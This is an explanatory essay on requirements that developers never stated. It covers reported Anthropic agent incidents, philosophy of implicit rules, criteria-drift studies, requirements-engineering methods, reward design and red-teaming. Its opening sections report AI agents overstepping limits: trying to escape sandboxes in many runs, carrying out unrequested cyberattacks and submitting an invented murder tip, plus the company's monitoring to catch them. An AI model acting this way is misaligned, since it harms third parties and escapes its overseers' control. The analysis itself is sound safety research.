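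Anthropic had prepared some deliberately impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks designed to teach such boundaries, and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the boundary tasks made the model lazy. It now considers removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of them averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model.

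Users want an agent that doesn't give up easily or keep asking questions. They also want it to stop at the right moment, but if it loses that ability, its developers may not notice until it gets a task it can't complete.

### Environments that developers never see

A company that releases a general-purpose agent cannot list every setting in which it will be used, whereas Waymo can list the cities where its cars carry passengers, and YouTube's engineers know that their rankings will run on YouTube. The same model may handle a murder tip form in one run and a government database in the next. In the Haiku 4.5 test, the pages were random, so the person who wrote the instructions could not have checked them all beforehand. Submitting a web form might sign a petition, book a hospital appointment or report a gas leak, and each calls for different care. A rule against submitting any form would have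 prevented the false tip, but it would also have ruled out many of the harmless tasks that people want agents to do.

An agent's surroundings can also change during a single run. The runs in the cybersecurity incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Two of the exercises began with a working target and later became impossible. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm beforehand that an exercise is solvable, but both of these exercises could have passed that check.

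With so many runs, even serious failures can go unnoticed by both the developer and the owners of the websites that agents misuse. To look for further incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. The incident involving the early version of Opus 4.6 took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. When the company first contacted the organisations affected by the other three incidents, the two that it could reach had not detected the activity.

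Anthropic simulated software and data tasks that its models could not complete within their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These results complicate the view Anthropic held in September that the behaviour in the cybersecurity incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. The October cases, although milder, came from everyday work such as statistics and filling in forms.

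Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the October failures, but notes that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use, according to a summary of its report by the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026). The company therefore also relies on additional training and monitoring. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitors reliably catch such behaviour. This restores the closed environment for Anthropic's own tests, but customers who need an agent to use the web can't work this way.

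## Did the developers hold the requirement before it was revealed?

Nobody at Anthropic had written a rule against its model sending invented murder tips to the police, but it seems natural to say that the company never wanted that. This could mean two things. On the dispositional account, the staff already held the requirement, because they would have objected if told of such a tip. On the constructive account, they had no requirement about tip forms until the case came up, and they formed one by judging it. Endorsing a requirement after seeing a violation fits both accounts, since people can endorse something they have only just decided. The difference matters to anyone collecting requirements before release, because interviews can't uncover a requirement that nobody has formed.

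### A disposition to object

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gives an example just after section 70 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) in which someone asks him to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. The other person protests that they didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the person must have thought of dice, and ruled them out, when giving the order. Presumably they did not. A defender of the dispositional account can build on this example.

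1. People can mean to exclude something without thinking of it, as the person who asked for a game did.
2. If no thought excluded the dice, something else about the person must have done so. The best candidate is a disposition: if asked beforehand about gambling, they would have said no.
3. Before release, developers had the same disposition towards the behaviour they later rejected.
4. So they already held the requirement.

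English judges use a similar idea to decide which unwritten terms belong in a contract. In Shirlaw v Southern Foundries (1939), a company had appointed Shirlaw managing director for ten years, but another firm took it over, changed its constitution and removed him. Lord Justice MacKinnon imagined an officious bystander suggesting an extra term while the two parties were making their agreement. If both would have answered "of course", the term was part of the contract all along.

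Courts do not imply a term into a contract just because it is desirable. In 1976 the Court of Appeal considered a garage that had to buy all its petrol from Shell, while Shell cut its prices for the garage's neighbours. The court refused to imply a term against abnormal discrimination, partly because Shell would not have agreed to it. By the same standard, if developers would have argued about a requirement, they did not already hold it.

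Premise 2 is the weak point, because being disposed to form a preference is different from having one. You may be certain to love a song when you first hear it, but you don't love it before then. Wittgenstein supports this objection in nearby remarks, where he says that nobody has drawn a boundary around the word "game", and that if someone else drew a sharp one, he couldn't accept it as the one he had always wanted to draw. But a concept with blurred edges can still clearly exclude some things, and gambling may be one of them when the players are children. The dispositional account is therefore more convincing when people would object at once than in borderline cases.

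### Open texture

The constructive account starts from borderline cases. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most words for things in the world have an "open texture", meaning that however carefully people define them, a case may turn up that the definition doesn't settle. Wittgenstein imagines a chair that vanishes when he goes to fetch it and later reappears, and nobody has a rule ready for whether to call it a chair.

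The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who later adopted Waismann's term, made a similar point about law. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, considers a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly excludes cars, but it is less clear about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart calls the clear cases the core of the rule and the debatable ones its penumbra. Applied to software, the argument runs:

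1. Developers express requirements in general words, which have a settled meaning only for standard cases.
2. A new environment produces cases that resemble the standard ones in some ways but not others.
3. Neither the words nor the facts determine how to classify such a case, so somebody has to decide.
4. Until somebody decides, no requirement covers the case.

The ban on "destructive" submissions in the instructions behind the false police tip is a good example, because the tip fell in its penumbra.

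Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart with an example that Schauer (2008) discusses in *Vehicles in the Park*. Suppose someone wants to mount a fully working military truck in the park as a war memorial. Most people would call it a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether the rule applies without considering its purpose. This threatens premise 3, because a purpose might settle a case that the words leave open. Hart saw that this argument could lead to describing judges as only "drawing out" what was already "latent" in the rule, and he went on to question that description.

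However, a rule's purpose can also leave some cases unsettled. A silent electric car might be acceptable if the council banned vehicles to keep the park quiet, but it should stay out if the ban was meant to protect children. A council that had only dealt with noisy, dangerous cars would never have had to choose between these purposes. Developers are often in this position because the same behavior serves several possible purposes in their first environment, just as every training level in CoinRun suited both "get the coin" and "go to the end".

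### Preferences made by asking

Psychologists have a different argument for the constructive account. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments in which people's preferences depended on how researchers asked about them. In one, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets, played with chips worth 25 cents each.

| | Possible win | Possible loss | Average gain |
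|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 12 chips (probability 11/12) | 24 chips (probability 1/12) | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 79 chips (probability 2/12) | 5 chips (probability 10/12) | 9 chips |

When the gamblers chose between these two bets, they split about evenly. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, as did 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. Such gamblers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a gambler prefers the safe bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. An experimenter can sell him the long shot for 12, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 8, leaving him with neither bet and 4 fewer chips.

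The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a preference exists before anyone asks about it, equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same preference.
2. Equivalent ways of asking often produce contradictory answers.
3. So people construct at least some of their preferences while answering.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the work on preference reversals. They listed 13 possible objections, but the reversals persisted in experiments that controlled for them. Later experiments eliminated the reversals by using markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have had stable preferences all along and needed practice to express them, but the practice could equally have created those preferences.

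Generalising from two bets with the same average gain is also risky, because someone who prices them inconsistently may still be quite certain that a robot mustn't strand a wheelchair user in traffic. Slovic applies the constructive view mainly to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

A road safety experiment in the same review is closer to the decisions developers face. When people chose between two programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Presumably they all wanted to save lives, but many had no settled view of how much to spend on saving them. Developers can likewise hold a requirement without having decided how much of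 another goal they would give up to meet it.

### Criteria drift

If people construct requirements by judging cases, their standards should change as they look at a system's output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this change in nine practitioners who had used language models in real products. Each spent up to 40 minutes thinking aloud while using EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks. The researchers supplied a task in which a model extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad and edited a list of criteria.

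Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Five of the nine participants added criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two people at first failed any answer containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Participants also disagreed about an instruction not to extract hashtags. One accepted "Nike" without the symbol, while another thought "#Nike" should produce no entity, a view they worked out only after grading several outputs.

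New criteria are compatible with the dispositional account, since a bad output may simply remind people of something they already wanted. The relaxed rule about proper nouns is harder to explain this way, because participants had already rejected the kind of output they later wanted to accept. But the study was small, and most participants kept the task and prompt the researchers gave them, so they had little reason to hold firm views about the task beforehand.

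Some apparent drift may also be noise. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance. One person's rating would have had to move by more than 4.4 points to show with confidence that their view had changed. The relative importance the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable, so people may score the same thing differently without wanting anything different. Noise is less likely to explain the change when participants stated a new criterion aloud and gave a reason for it.

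Later studies have found similar drift. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), 15 employees of one company refined their criteria while evaluating outputs, often by making them more specific. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues worked with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. Participants wrote criteria for a model's answers after reading only the prompt, then revised them after reading three answers. When one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a rule against both. She had 17 years of experience and would probably have objected to those diets at any time, so she seems to have already held this requirement.

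Other additions are harder to read as requirements that people already held. None of the experts wrote criteria about visual formatting when they had seen only the prompt. After they read the answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 such criteria and the teachers 1.8. Experts, lay users and language models all began to ask for features that the answers already contained. Szymanski and colleagues wonder whether this is drift or overfitting to the examples. An example can evidently give people a requirement as well as remind them of one. Participants also had more time to think in the second stage, and no comparison group had the extra time without seeing answers.

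### Three tests

Three kinds of evidence can help distinguish a requirement people already held from one they formed when they saw a failure, though none is decisive.

The officious bystander test relies on immediate endorsement, because people who already object to something shouldn't need to weigh it up. But a company facing bad publicity has a reason to say "of course" whatever it thought before, and a preference formed during a decision may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that preferences that had shifted while people made a decision returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another, so asking the developers again later is worthwhile.

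Agreement among people asked separately is also evidence that they already held the requirement, because people who were making up their answers would probably make up different ones. But in the casino experiment, the way of asking produced the agreement. Nearly everyone put a higher price on the long shot, even though their choices between the bets were evenly split. Agreement is stronger evidence when it holds across different forms of the question.

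What developers did before the failure is the hardest evidence to fake, because the failure had not yet revealed the requirement. They may have spent money, turned down a feature or corrected a colleague in a way that makes sense only if they held the requirement. Often there is no such record, because the old environment never gave them an occasion to act on the requirement.

Applied to Watson for Oncology and to Facebook's "meaningful social interactions", the tests give different results.

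| Test | Watson: recommend treatments the patient can get | Facebook: don't promote hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate endorsement | IBM did not defend the unobtainable treatments, and said hospitals could adjust for cost and availability | Data scientists proposed a remedy, but the policy chief called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic" |
| Separate agreement | Researchers in South Korea and China independently traced disagreements with Watson to drug access | Users and political parties in several countries complained, but staff inside the company disagreed |
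| Earlier conduct | The doctors who trained Watson chose among drugs they could prescribe | The 2018 ranking was meant to be better for users, but also to stop a decline in comments |

The Watson case passes all three tests. Nobody formally surveyed the people responsible, but they very likely already wanted patients to get treatments that were available.

The road safety experiment suggests why Facebook's case is mixed. Many people at the company probably wanted less hostility, but they had not agreed on how many comments and reshares they would give up for it. The company may have settled this only when Mark Zuckerberg required that a wider remedy not materially harm the main metric. Its leaders may also have always put the metric first without needing to say so, and the tests can't rule that out.

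### Incomplete contracts

Both accounts concern whether the requirement was in the developers' minds. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest looking for it elsewhere. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what should happen in every possible situation, and they recognise that people can rarely write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200. The order looks complete, but the parties don't intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

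They argue that rewards for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers can't think of everything, working out every case takes time and money, and they don't know how to express some conditions in a form a system can learn. Some gaps are deliberate. People who expect to know more later may leave a contract term open and renegotiate it, and a developer may similarly plan to revise a reward after seeing how the system behaves. In that case the developer knew that they had not yet formed a requirement on that point.

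When a contract has a gap, law and custom often fill it. The buyer of the peas doesn't need to have thought about hurricanes, because a court can supply the missing term. So a requirement can exist in a community before any developer has thought about it. The makers of the delivery robot that blocked Emily Ackerman's way may never have considered kerb ramps, but most pedestrians already know to leave a ramp clear for someone in a wheelchair. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to be able to draw on shared law and custom when their instructions don't cover a situation.

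### Whose requirement is it?

However, a community doesn't always agree. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count the designer, the user and others affected among the people whose values matter. They also cite a result from economics that no coherent measure of what is best for society can rest only on each person's assessment of their own welfare. Somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, so any system won't match some people's values.

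The officious bystander questions only the two parties to the contract. School pupils and people who live near a robotaxi depot are not parties, and they might answer differently. In Austin, the school district wanted no Waymo rides during pickup and dropoff hours, while Waymo wanted to keep running. Both knew what they wanted without seeing another violation. Asking whether "the" requirement existed beforehand is misleading in this case, because only the district held it.

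It is therefore clearer to record who holds each requirement. If people disagree about one, someone with authority has to settle the matter, and the settlement may be new to everyone. For example, a city might settle a dispute over robotaxis near schools by allowing them at reduced speed, which neither side had asked for. Interviews held in advance could have revealed the disagreement but not that rule.

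### Drawing out and prompting

Elicitation, which means getting people to state requirements before release, has to work differently in the two cases. A question can draw out a requirement that people already hold if it describes the right situation. If an analyst had asked a Korean oncologist, "Should the program recommend a drug that insurance won't cover?", the oncologist would probably have said no immediately. The analyst's main difficulty is knowing which question to ask, as with any unknown known.

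To prompt a requirement that people have not yet formed, the analyst needs to give them examples to judge. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models this formally for a conversation between a user and an AI assistant. At each turn, the user has a set of requirements, and there are refinements they have not formed but could adopt if the conversation brought them up. The user can state only the requirements they already have. Someone who has asked for a poem about an animal may see one about a dog and realise that they want the poem to be about a pet. Under these assumptions, asking "is there anything else you want?" can't produce that answer. The model assumes that preferences form this way and does not prove it, but it shows why a long questionnaire could still miss requirements.

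The choice of examples affects the result. An analyst who shows people only neatly formatted answers may get a list of formatting rules. Slovic quotes a recommendation that people who design surveys of environmental values should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". For a developer, this means showing examples that differ in more than one way, asking about them in more than one form, and revisiting earlier judgements when a criterion changes. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study, who had started by choosing criteria, said the tool should make everyone review at least 20 outputs first. Twenty outputs from the old environment would still be a poor guide to the new one, because people can judge only the examples somebody has thought to collect or invent.

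## How much can requirements engineering find before deployment?

Requirements engineers try to collect or invent examples that reveal hidden requirements before a system goes into use, but such requirements remain a common complaint. Daniel Méndez Fernández, Stefan Wagner and colleagues surveyed 228 companies in ten countries for *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2017). The problem companies named most often was incomplete or hidden requirements, which nearly half listed among their main problems.

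### Interviews, scenarios and prototypes

In an interview, people tell an analyst from memory what they do and what they need. A scenario, which is a step-by-step story of someone using the system, gives them something to correct. A hospital pharmacist who never mentions lifts in an interview may object to a story in which a robot takes one ahead of a patient's bed. A prototype is a rough version that people can try, and it prompts reactions to details that few would think to describe. The studies of criteria drift suggest that it may also give people requirements they did not have before.

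Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006), in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, reviewed the empirical studies and found that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. They also found that card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to be less effective, and that the analyst's experience did not seem to matter.

These results rank techniques against one another, and even the best could miss a great deal. Researchers score a technique by comparing what it finds with what they think there was to find, which leaves out unknown unknowns. In *Requirements elicitation*, Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013) judged the techniques relatively mature but called unknown unknowns the most difficult question.

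### Observation at work

DNV, a maritime services company, inspects ships and issues the certificates they need to sail in international waters. It was replacing the software that its roughly 1,000 surveyors use to plan inspections and record faults. The developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, then tested designs with members of the same group by video call every two or three months.

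In *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023) studied what this process had missed. They interviewed nine surveyors, developers and managers, and spent more than 80 hours watching surveyors at work, including inside storage tanks and up crane towers.

They found that surveyors often had to record faults in short, unpredictable breaks, such as while a crew tested a tank for gas. The software required so many taps that surveyors took photographs or made handwritten notes instead. DNV had also added a chat function, hoping to keep a record of how surveyors solved difficult problems, but surveyors discussed those by phone. The old checklists had marked new items in red, and when an earlier switch to a new system dropped this feature, surveyors had to search through menus to find out what had changed.

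In interviews, the surveyors simplified their work and left out details that are hard for anyone who hasn't been aboard to follow. On a ship, they could explain their work by pointing to what was happening around them. Sporsem and colleagues class the interrupted workflow as an unknown unknown. The surveyors knew that they took breaks, but neither they nor the developers had realised that the breaks mattered to the design.

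The study had no comparison group and did not test whether observation led to better software. Observation before release is also limited to how people work without the new system. An analyst could watch hospital porters for a month without learning that a robot, once introduced, would block their way.

### Obstacle analysis for a hospital robot

Analysts can also question a design's assumptions without waiting for someone to raise a problem. Van Lamsweerde and Letier point out in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* that first drafts of goals and assumptions tend to be too ideal. For example, an ambulance service may plan for an ambulance to reach every incident promptly, but the nearest free vehicle could be too far away or the caller could give a confused location. Conditions like these, which would prevent a goal from being met, are called obstacles. Obstacle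 analysis looks for them before the software exists, while it is still possible to change who does what.

Suppose a company wants to send a delivery robot into a hospital. Its analysts could proceed as follows.

1. They state a goal: medicines reach the ward within 20 minutes of an order.
2. They divide the goal until each part is the job of one person, device or program. One part falls to the robot's software, which must stop when something is in the way and continue when the path is clear. Another falls to the people and things in the corridor, which must move out of the robot's way within a minute. The company can't enforce that part, so it is an assumption.
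3. They look for ways in which the assumption could be false.
4. They decide which of these are likely or serious enough to deal with.
5. They change the design, the goal or the division of work, and then check the new version in the same way.

For the third step, Kang's *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems* suggests borrowing from HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method that safety engineers use. In HAZOP, analysts apply guide words, such as NOT and MORE, to a statement to generate ways it could fail. For the statement "whatever blocks the robot moves away within a minute", the guide words might produce the following.

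| Guide word | How the assumption fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | Someone has left a box in the corridor | The robot waits until its battery runs down |
| MORE | A patient's bed waits ten minutes for a lift | The medicine is late |
| AS WELL AS | A second robot stops behind the first | Together they block the corridor |
| REVERSE | A porter pushing a bed waits for the robot to move | Neither moves |

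The company could weaken the goal, so that a blocked robot only has to alert the ward that the medicine will be late. It could add a goal, such as backing up to a wider part of the corridor after 30 seconds. Or it could have a porter carry urgent medicines. Each change brings new assumptions, so the analysis has to be repeated. For instance, backing up is safe only if nobody is standing behind the robot.

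The first row of the table describes what happened in the Danish hospital basement, and the last resembles the porters' complaint there. Spending an afternoon on such a table might have warned the hospital, although the table is much easier to fill in once one knows what went wrong. The stated goal also covers only part of what the hospital wants. A robot that delays a patient's bed by three minutes can still deliver its medicine on time, so the delay is not an obstacle to that goal, and somebody has to notice separately that it matters.

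Van Lamsweerde and Letier give a formal condition for having found enough obstacles. A list O₁ to Oₙ is complete for a goal G if the goal is certain to hold whenever none of them occurs:

¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom ⊨ G

¬ means "not", and Dom is the set of statements about the environment that the analysts have written down. A list can therefore pass this test and still miss an obstacle if one of those statements is false in the new hospital.

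Kang calls a difference between the expected environment and the actual one an environmental deviation. When the specification meets the requirement in the expected environment but not in the actual one, engineers must revise it to work in both. Since they won't anticipate every deviation, Kang also proposes a monitor that watches the environment after release. If the monitor detects a deviation that engineers anticipated, it triggers the response they planned. For any other deviation, it triggers a drastic fail-safe, such as an orderly shutdown. This suits much ordinary software, but a robot that shuts down in a corridor or on a kerb ramp may cause harm by doing so.

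### What guide words leave out

Guide words focus analysts on whatever they apply the words to. In *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) describe analysing a design for a robot waiter over six sessions in 2011. They applied a standard set of guide words to some of the robot's tasks, such as picking up a drink. This worked well for internal errors, such as a gripper that fails to close, but the only outside objects it brought up were those the robot needed for its job. A child running across the room, for example, would not come up because serving a drink does not involve one. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that such word lists look so complete that a manufacturer may believe its analysis is complete too.

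Dogramadzi and colleagues proposed surveying the environment first, under three headings: background features such as floors and lighting, objects, and agents such as people, animals and other robots. A student used the headings to prepare for a robot that would guide residents around a care home. The student's list included lifts, full-length mirrors, wet floors, stretchers, guide dogs and children playing with the robot. This is much closer to what a hospital robot would encounter, but it came from brainstorming, without a visit to a care home. They say that a commercial product would need a survey of the actual site. In another trial, four people new to the method identified many hazards in under two hours, but they needed the researchers' help and had trouble with one column of the form.

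Other tests also suggest that a good form cannot replace knowledge. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) describes a guide-word method whose developers had used it on several robot projects. They found the tables easy to produce, but needed a high level of expertise to turn the entries into hazards. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays, and brought in clinicians at the start to help define the procedure under analysis (*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*). Developers of other hospital robots may have little to start from, because according to *Boosting the hospital by integrating mobile robotic assistance systems*, nobody had yet collected and analysed the requirements that different hospital environments impose.

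Engineers can miss requirements before deployment even when they have every reason to be careful, as they do with spacecraft. In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* (2004), Robyn Lutz and Inés Carmen Mikulski examined nearly 200 anomalies on seven spacecraft. The anomalies often revealed unrecorded software requirements that had to be met for the spacecraft to work correctly. The causes included rare events and deteriorated hardware. The study doesn't show what share of all requirements the engineers had missed, because requirements they found before launch caused no anomalies.

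### Searching simulated environments

Simulation lets engineers work back from a failure to the assumption behind it. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, did this with an automatic braking system that uses a trained image model to detect pedestrians. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules for building scenarios from parts such as the type of pedestrian, the weather and the direction of crossing. A program then generated new scenarios from earlier ones, favouring those that made the simulated car crash, brake late or brake for no reason.

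The system detected adults fairly reliably but consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to brake. It also missed children in fog. Bennaceur and colleagues grouped the failures under three obstacles: some pedestrians looked small to the camera, some were hard to pick out because of their clothing or a cluttered background, and fog obscured others. They also compared several repairs.

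| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger image model | More accurate, but 28% slower, so the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Retraining on 50 of the failures | Almost no improvement |
| Retraining on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Braking gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

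The developers had required the car to avoid pedestrians from the start, so under the four-way test for telling failures apart, this was a stated requirement that the system did not meet. The search revealed a hidden assumption about the environment, that every pedestrian would look large and clear enough to detect. It also forced the researchers to decide how much fog the car must handle. They included moderate fog but treated extreme fog as outside the car's intended use. Even with a simulator to detect collisions, people have to decide whether the car should have been driving in those conditions at all.

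Some of the tests were small, with only five runs in fog for each type of pedestrian. Bennaceur and colleagues also acknowledge that the search covers only what the grammar can express. The reported experiments varied factors such as size, clothing and weather. The software can also add pets and people running, but only because someone thought to include them.

### One reward for each environment

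Designers of learning systems often write one reward and adjust it until it works in every test environment. A change that fixes one environment may break another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, instead let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. For a household robot arm, one reward might handle a room with a vase, and another a room with a person in it. Software then combines them by extending inverse reward design:

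P(w\* = w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) · … · P(w̃ₙ | w, M̃ₙ)

As before, w\* is the list of weights that expresses what the designer wants, and each w̃ is the list they wrote for one environment, M̃. A candidate w scores well if it explains all the written rewards together. The vase room gives evidence mainly about the weight on vases and the other room mainly about the weight on people, so together they narrow down both.

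Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people designing rewards for a grid world and 60 designing them for a simulated robot arm. Each person used both methods. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and reduced regret (how far behaviour falls short of the best possible) in new environments by 69.8%. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, participants had to consider all the features at once with either method, and the two methods did about equally well.

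However, the researchers showed participants the correct route and asked for a reward that would produce it, so the participants did not have to work out what they wanted. The study therefore shows that people can express a known wish more accurately this way, but not that they would discover wishes they didn't know they had. The method might also help with discovery, because a designer who has to write a reward for a room with a vase has to think about the vase, but someone still has to choose that room.

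### Choosing the most useful question

A program can also choose what to ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who wants software to buy her plane tickets. She adjusts its reward until it picks the right flight, a direct daytime one for $7, from a sample list. She would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, but she forgets to say so because the software never wrongly picks a night flight from that list, and it later buys her a night flight.

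The program could have found this out by asking about flights that were not the best on the list. It offers Alice two rewards, one that would choose a $6 night flight and another that would choose an $8 daytime flight. Her choice of the second reveals that she dislikes night flights. To select such questions, the program calculates how much it expects to learn from each:

information = H(answer) − average H(answer, if Alice's wishes were known)

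H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An answer that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer known for certain has an entropy of 0. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to Alice being willing to pay $3 to avoid a night flight and to her not minding one.

| Choice offered to Alice | Uncertainty now | Uncertainty if her wishes were known | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
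| The same daytime flight at $6 or $8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two identical flights | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A $6 night flight or an $8 daytime flight | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

The program can already predict the answer to the first question, and the answer to the second would be random whatever Alice wanted. Only the third question can distinguish between the two possibilities.

In simulations, small questions selected at random led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, after as few as five answers. Carefully selected questions did better still. A program imitating a designer gave the answers, so these experiments did not test the method with real people. Mindermann and colleagues note that the method learns nothing about a feature absent from the training environment, such as lava in the earlier example. It could discover Alice's dislike of night flights because the sample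 list included a night flight.

### Language models as interviewers

Language models can ask more open-ended questions. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) tested a chatbot in 33 simulated interviews. The chatbot made about as many interviewing mistakes as human interviewers do and drew out a large share of the requirements. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) compared follow-up questions written by people with ones written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's questions were no worse in clarity, relevance or informativeness, and they were better when the researchers gave the model a list of common interviewing mistakes to avoid.

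Newer models probably interview better than these did. But researchers need a list of requirements before a simulated interview starts so they can count how many the chatbot finds. The interview therefore tests whether a model can draw out unknown knowns, not whether it would think to ask about something that neither the customer nor the researchers had considered.

### The need to imagine the new environment

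All these techniques depend on someone visiting or imagining the new environment, and simulation does not remove that need. For example, a grammar with 10 kinds of people, 8 places and 6 conditions can produce 480 scenarios. If it leaves out wheelchair users, it misses another 48, and no amount of searching through the original 480 will find them.

Defenders of simulation can reply that computers easily generate combinations that people are poor at imagining. A language model can also suggest missing ingredients, because it is trained on descriptions of far more hospitals than any engineer will visit. This reply is good when the relevant fact is written down somewhere. For example, a model asked what might prevent a patient in Seoul from getting a recommended drug could well have listed insurance. The reply is less convincing for facts that few people have recorded, such as how ship surveyors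 use their breaks, or for behaviour that develops only after release, such as porters locking robots in rooms. A model's output might include these too, but somebody would have to pick them out from hundreds of other suggestions.

Four questions help in comparing these techniques with other ways of finding requirements.

| Technique | What must people know in advance? | Who or what recognises the failure? | Which environment does it sample? | What does a discovery cost? |
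|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, scenarios and prototypes | Whom to ask, and roughly what about | The person asked | One that people remember or imagine | Staff and customers' time |
| Observation | Where people will use the system | The observer, with the workers' help | The real one, before the system arrives | Travel, access and days of watching |
| Obstacle analysis | The goals and the main facts about the site | The analysts | An imagined one | Experts' time |
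| Simulated search | The ingredients of a scenario, and a requirement a program can check | A rule, after people decide which scenarios count | A simulated one | Building the simulator, then computing time |
| Separate rewards and selected questions | Which features might matter | The designer | A few chosen test environments | The designer's time |

All of these discoveries can be made without a patient or pedestrian coming to harm, and some take less effort than they seem to. Companies often avoid observation because of its cost, but DNV's workshop took 150 working days of surveyors' time (three days for each of 50 people), while the 80 hours of observation come to about ten working days, not counting travel, protective equipment and analysis. DNV's developers had already asked to visit a ship, and one who was helping to write software for inspecting tankers had never been on one.

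## What does red-teaming find, and what does it miss?

Red-teaming usually starts later than requirements work, once developers have a working system and testers can try to make it fail before anyone else does. Testers can see what the system does instead of predicting it, but they still choose what to try, and somebody has to decide which results count as failures. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, in exercises that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour.

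### Two jobs with one name

Sometimes testers look for inputs that make the system break a rule its developers have already stated, such as "never help anyone build a weapon". To reveal an implicit requirement, testers have to look for behaviour that the developers would reject but have no rule against.

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares testing a known rule to finding a needle in a haystack, and testing without one to looking for "a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles". It also argues that if a program can already recognise a failure, searching for examples has limited value, because developers could use that program to filter the system's output. This is a little too dismissive, since testers also find gaps in filters.

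OpenAI found a missing rule while testing GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested the model in four phases from March to June 2024. On rare occasions during testing, the model answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI already worried about people cloning voices for fraud, but nobody had asked for these imitations. A model that only writes text can't imitate a user's voice, even if a separate program reads its words aloud, so developers hadn't needed a rule that the model speak only in the assistant's voice.

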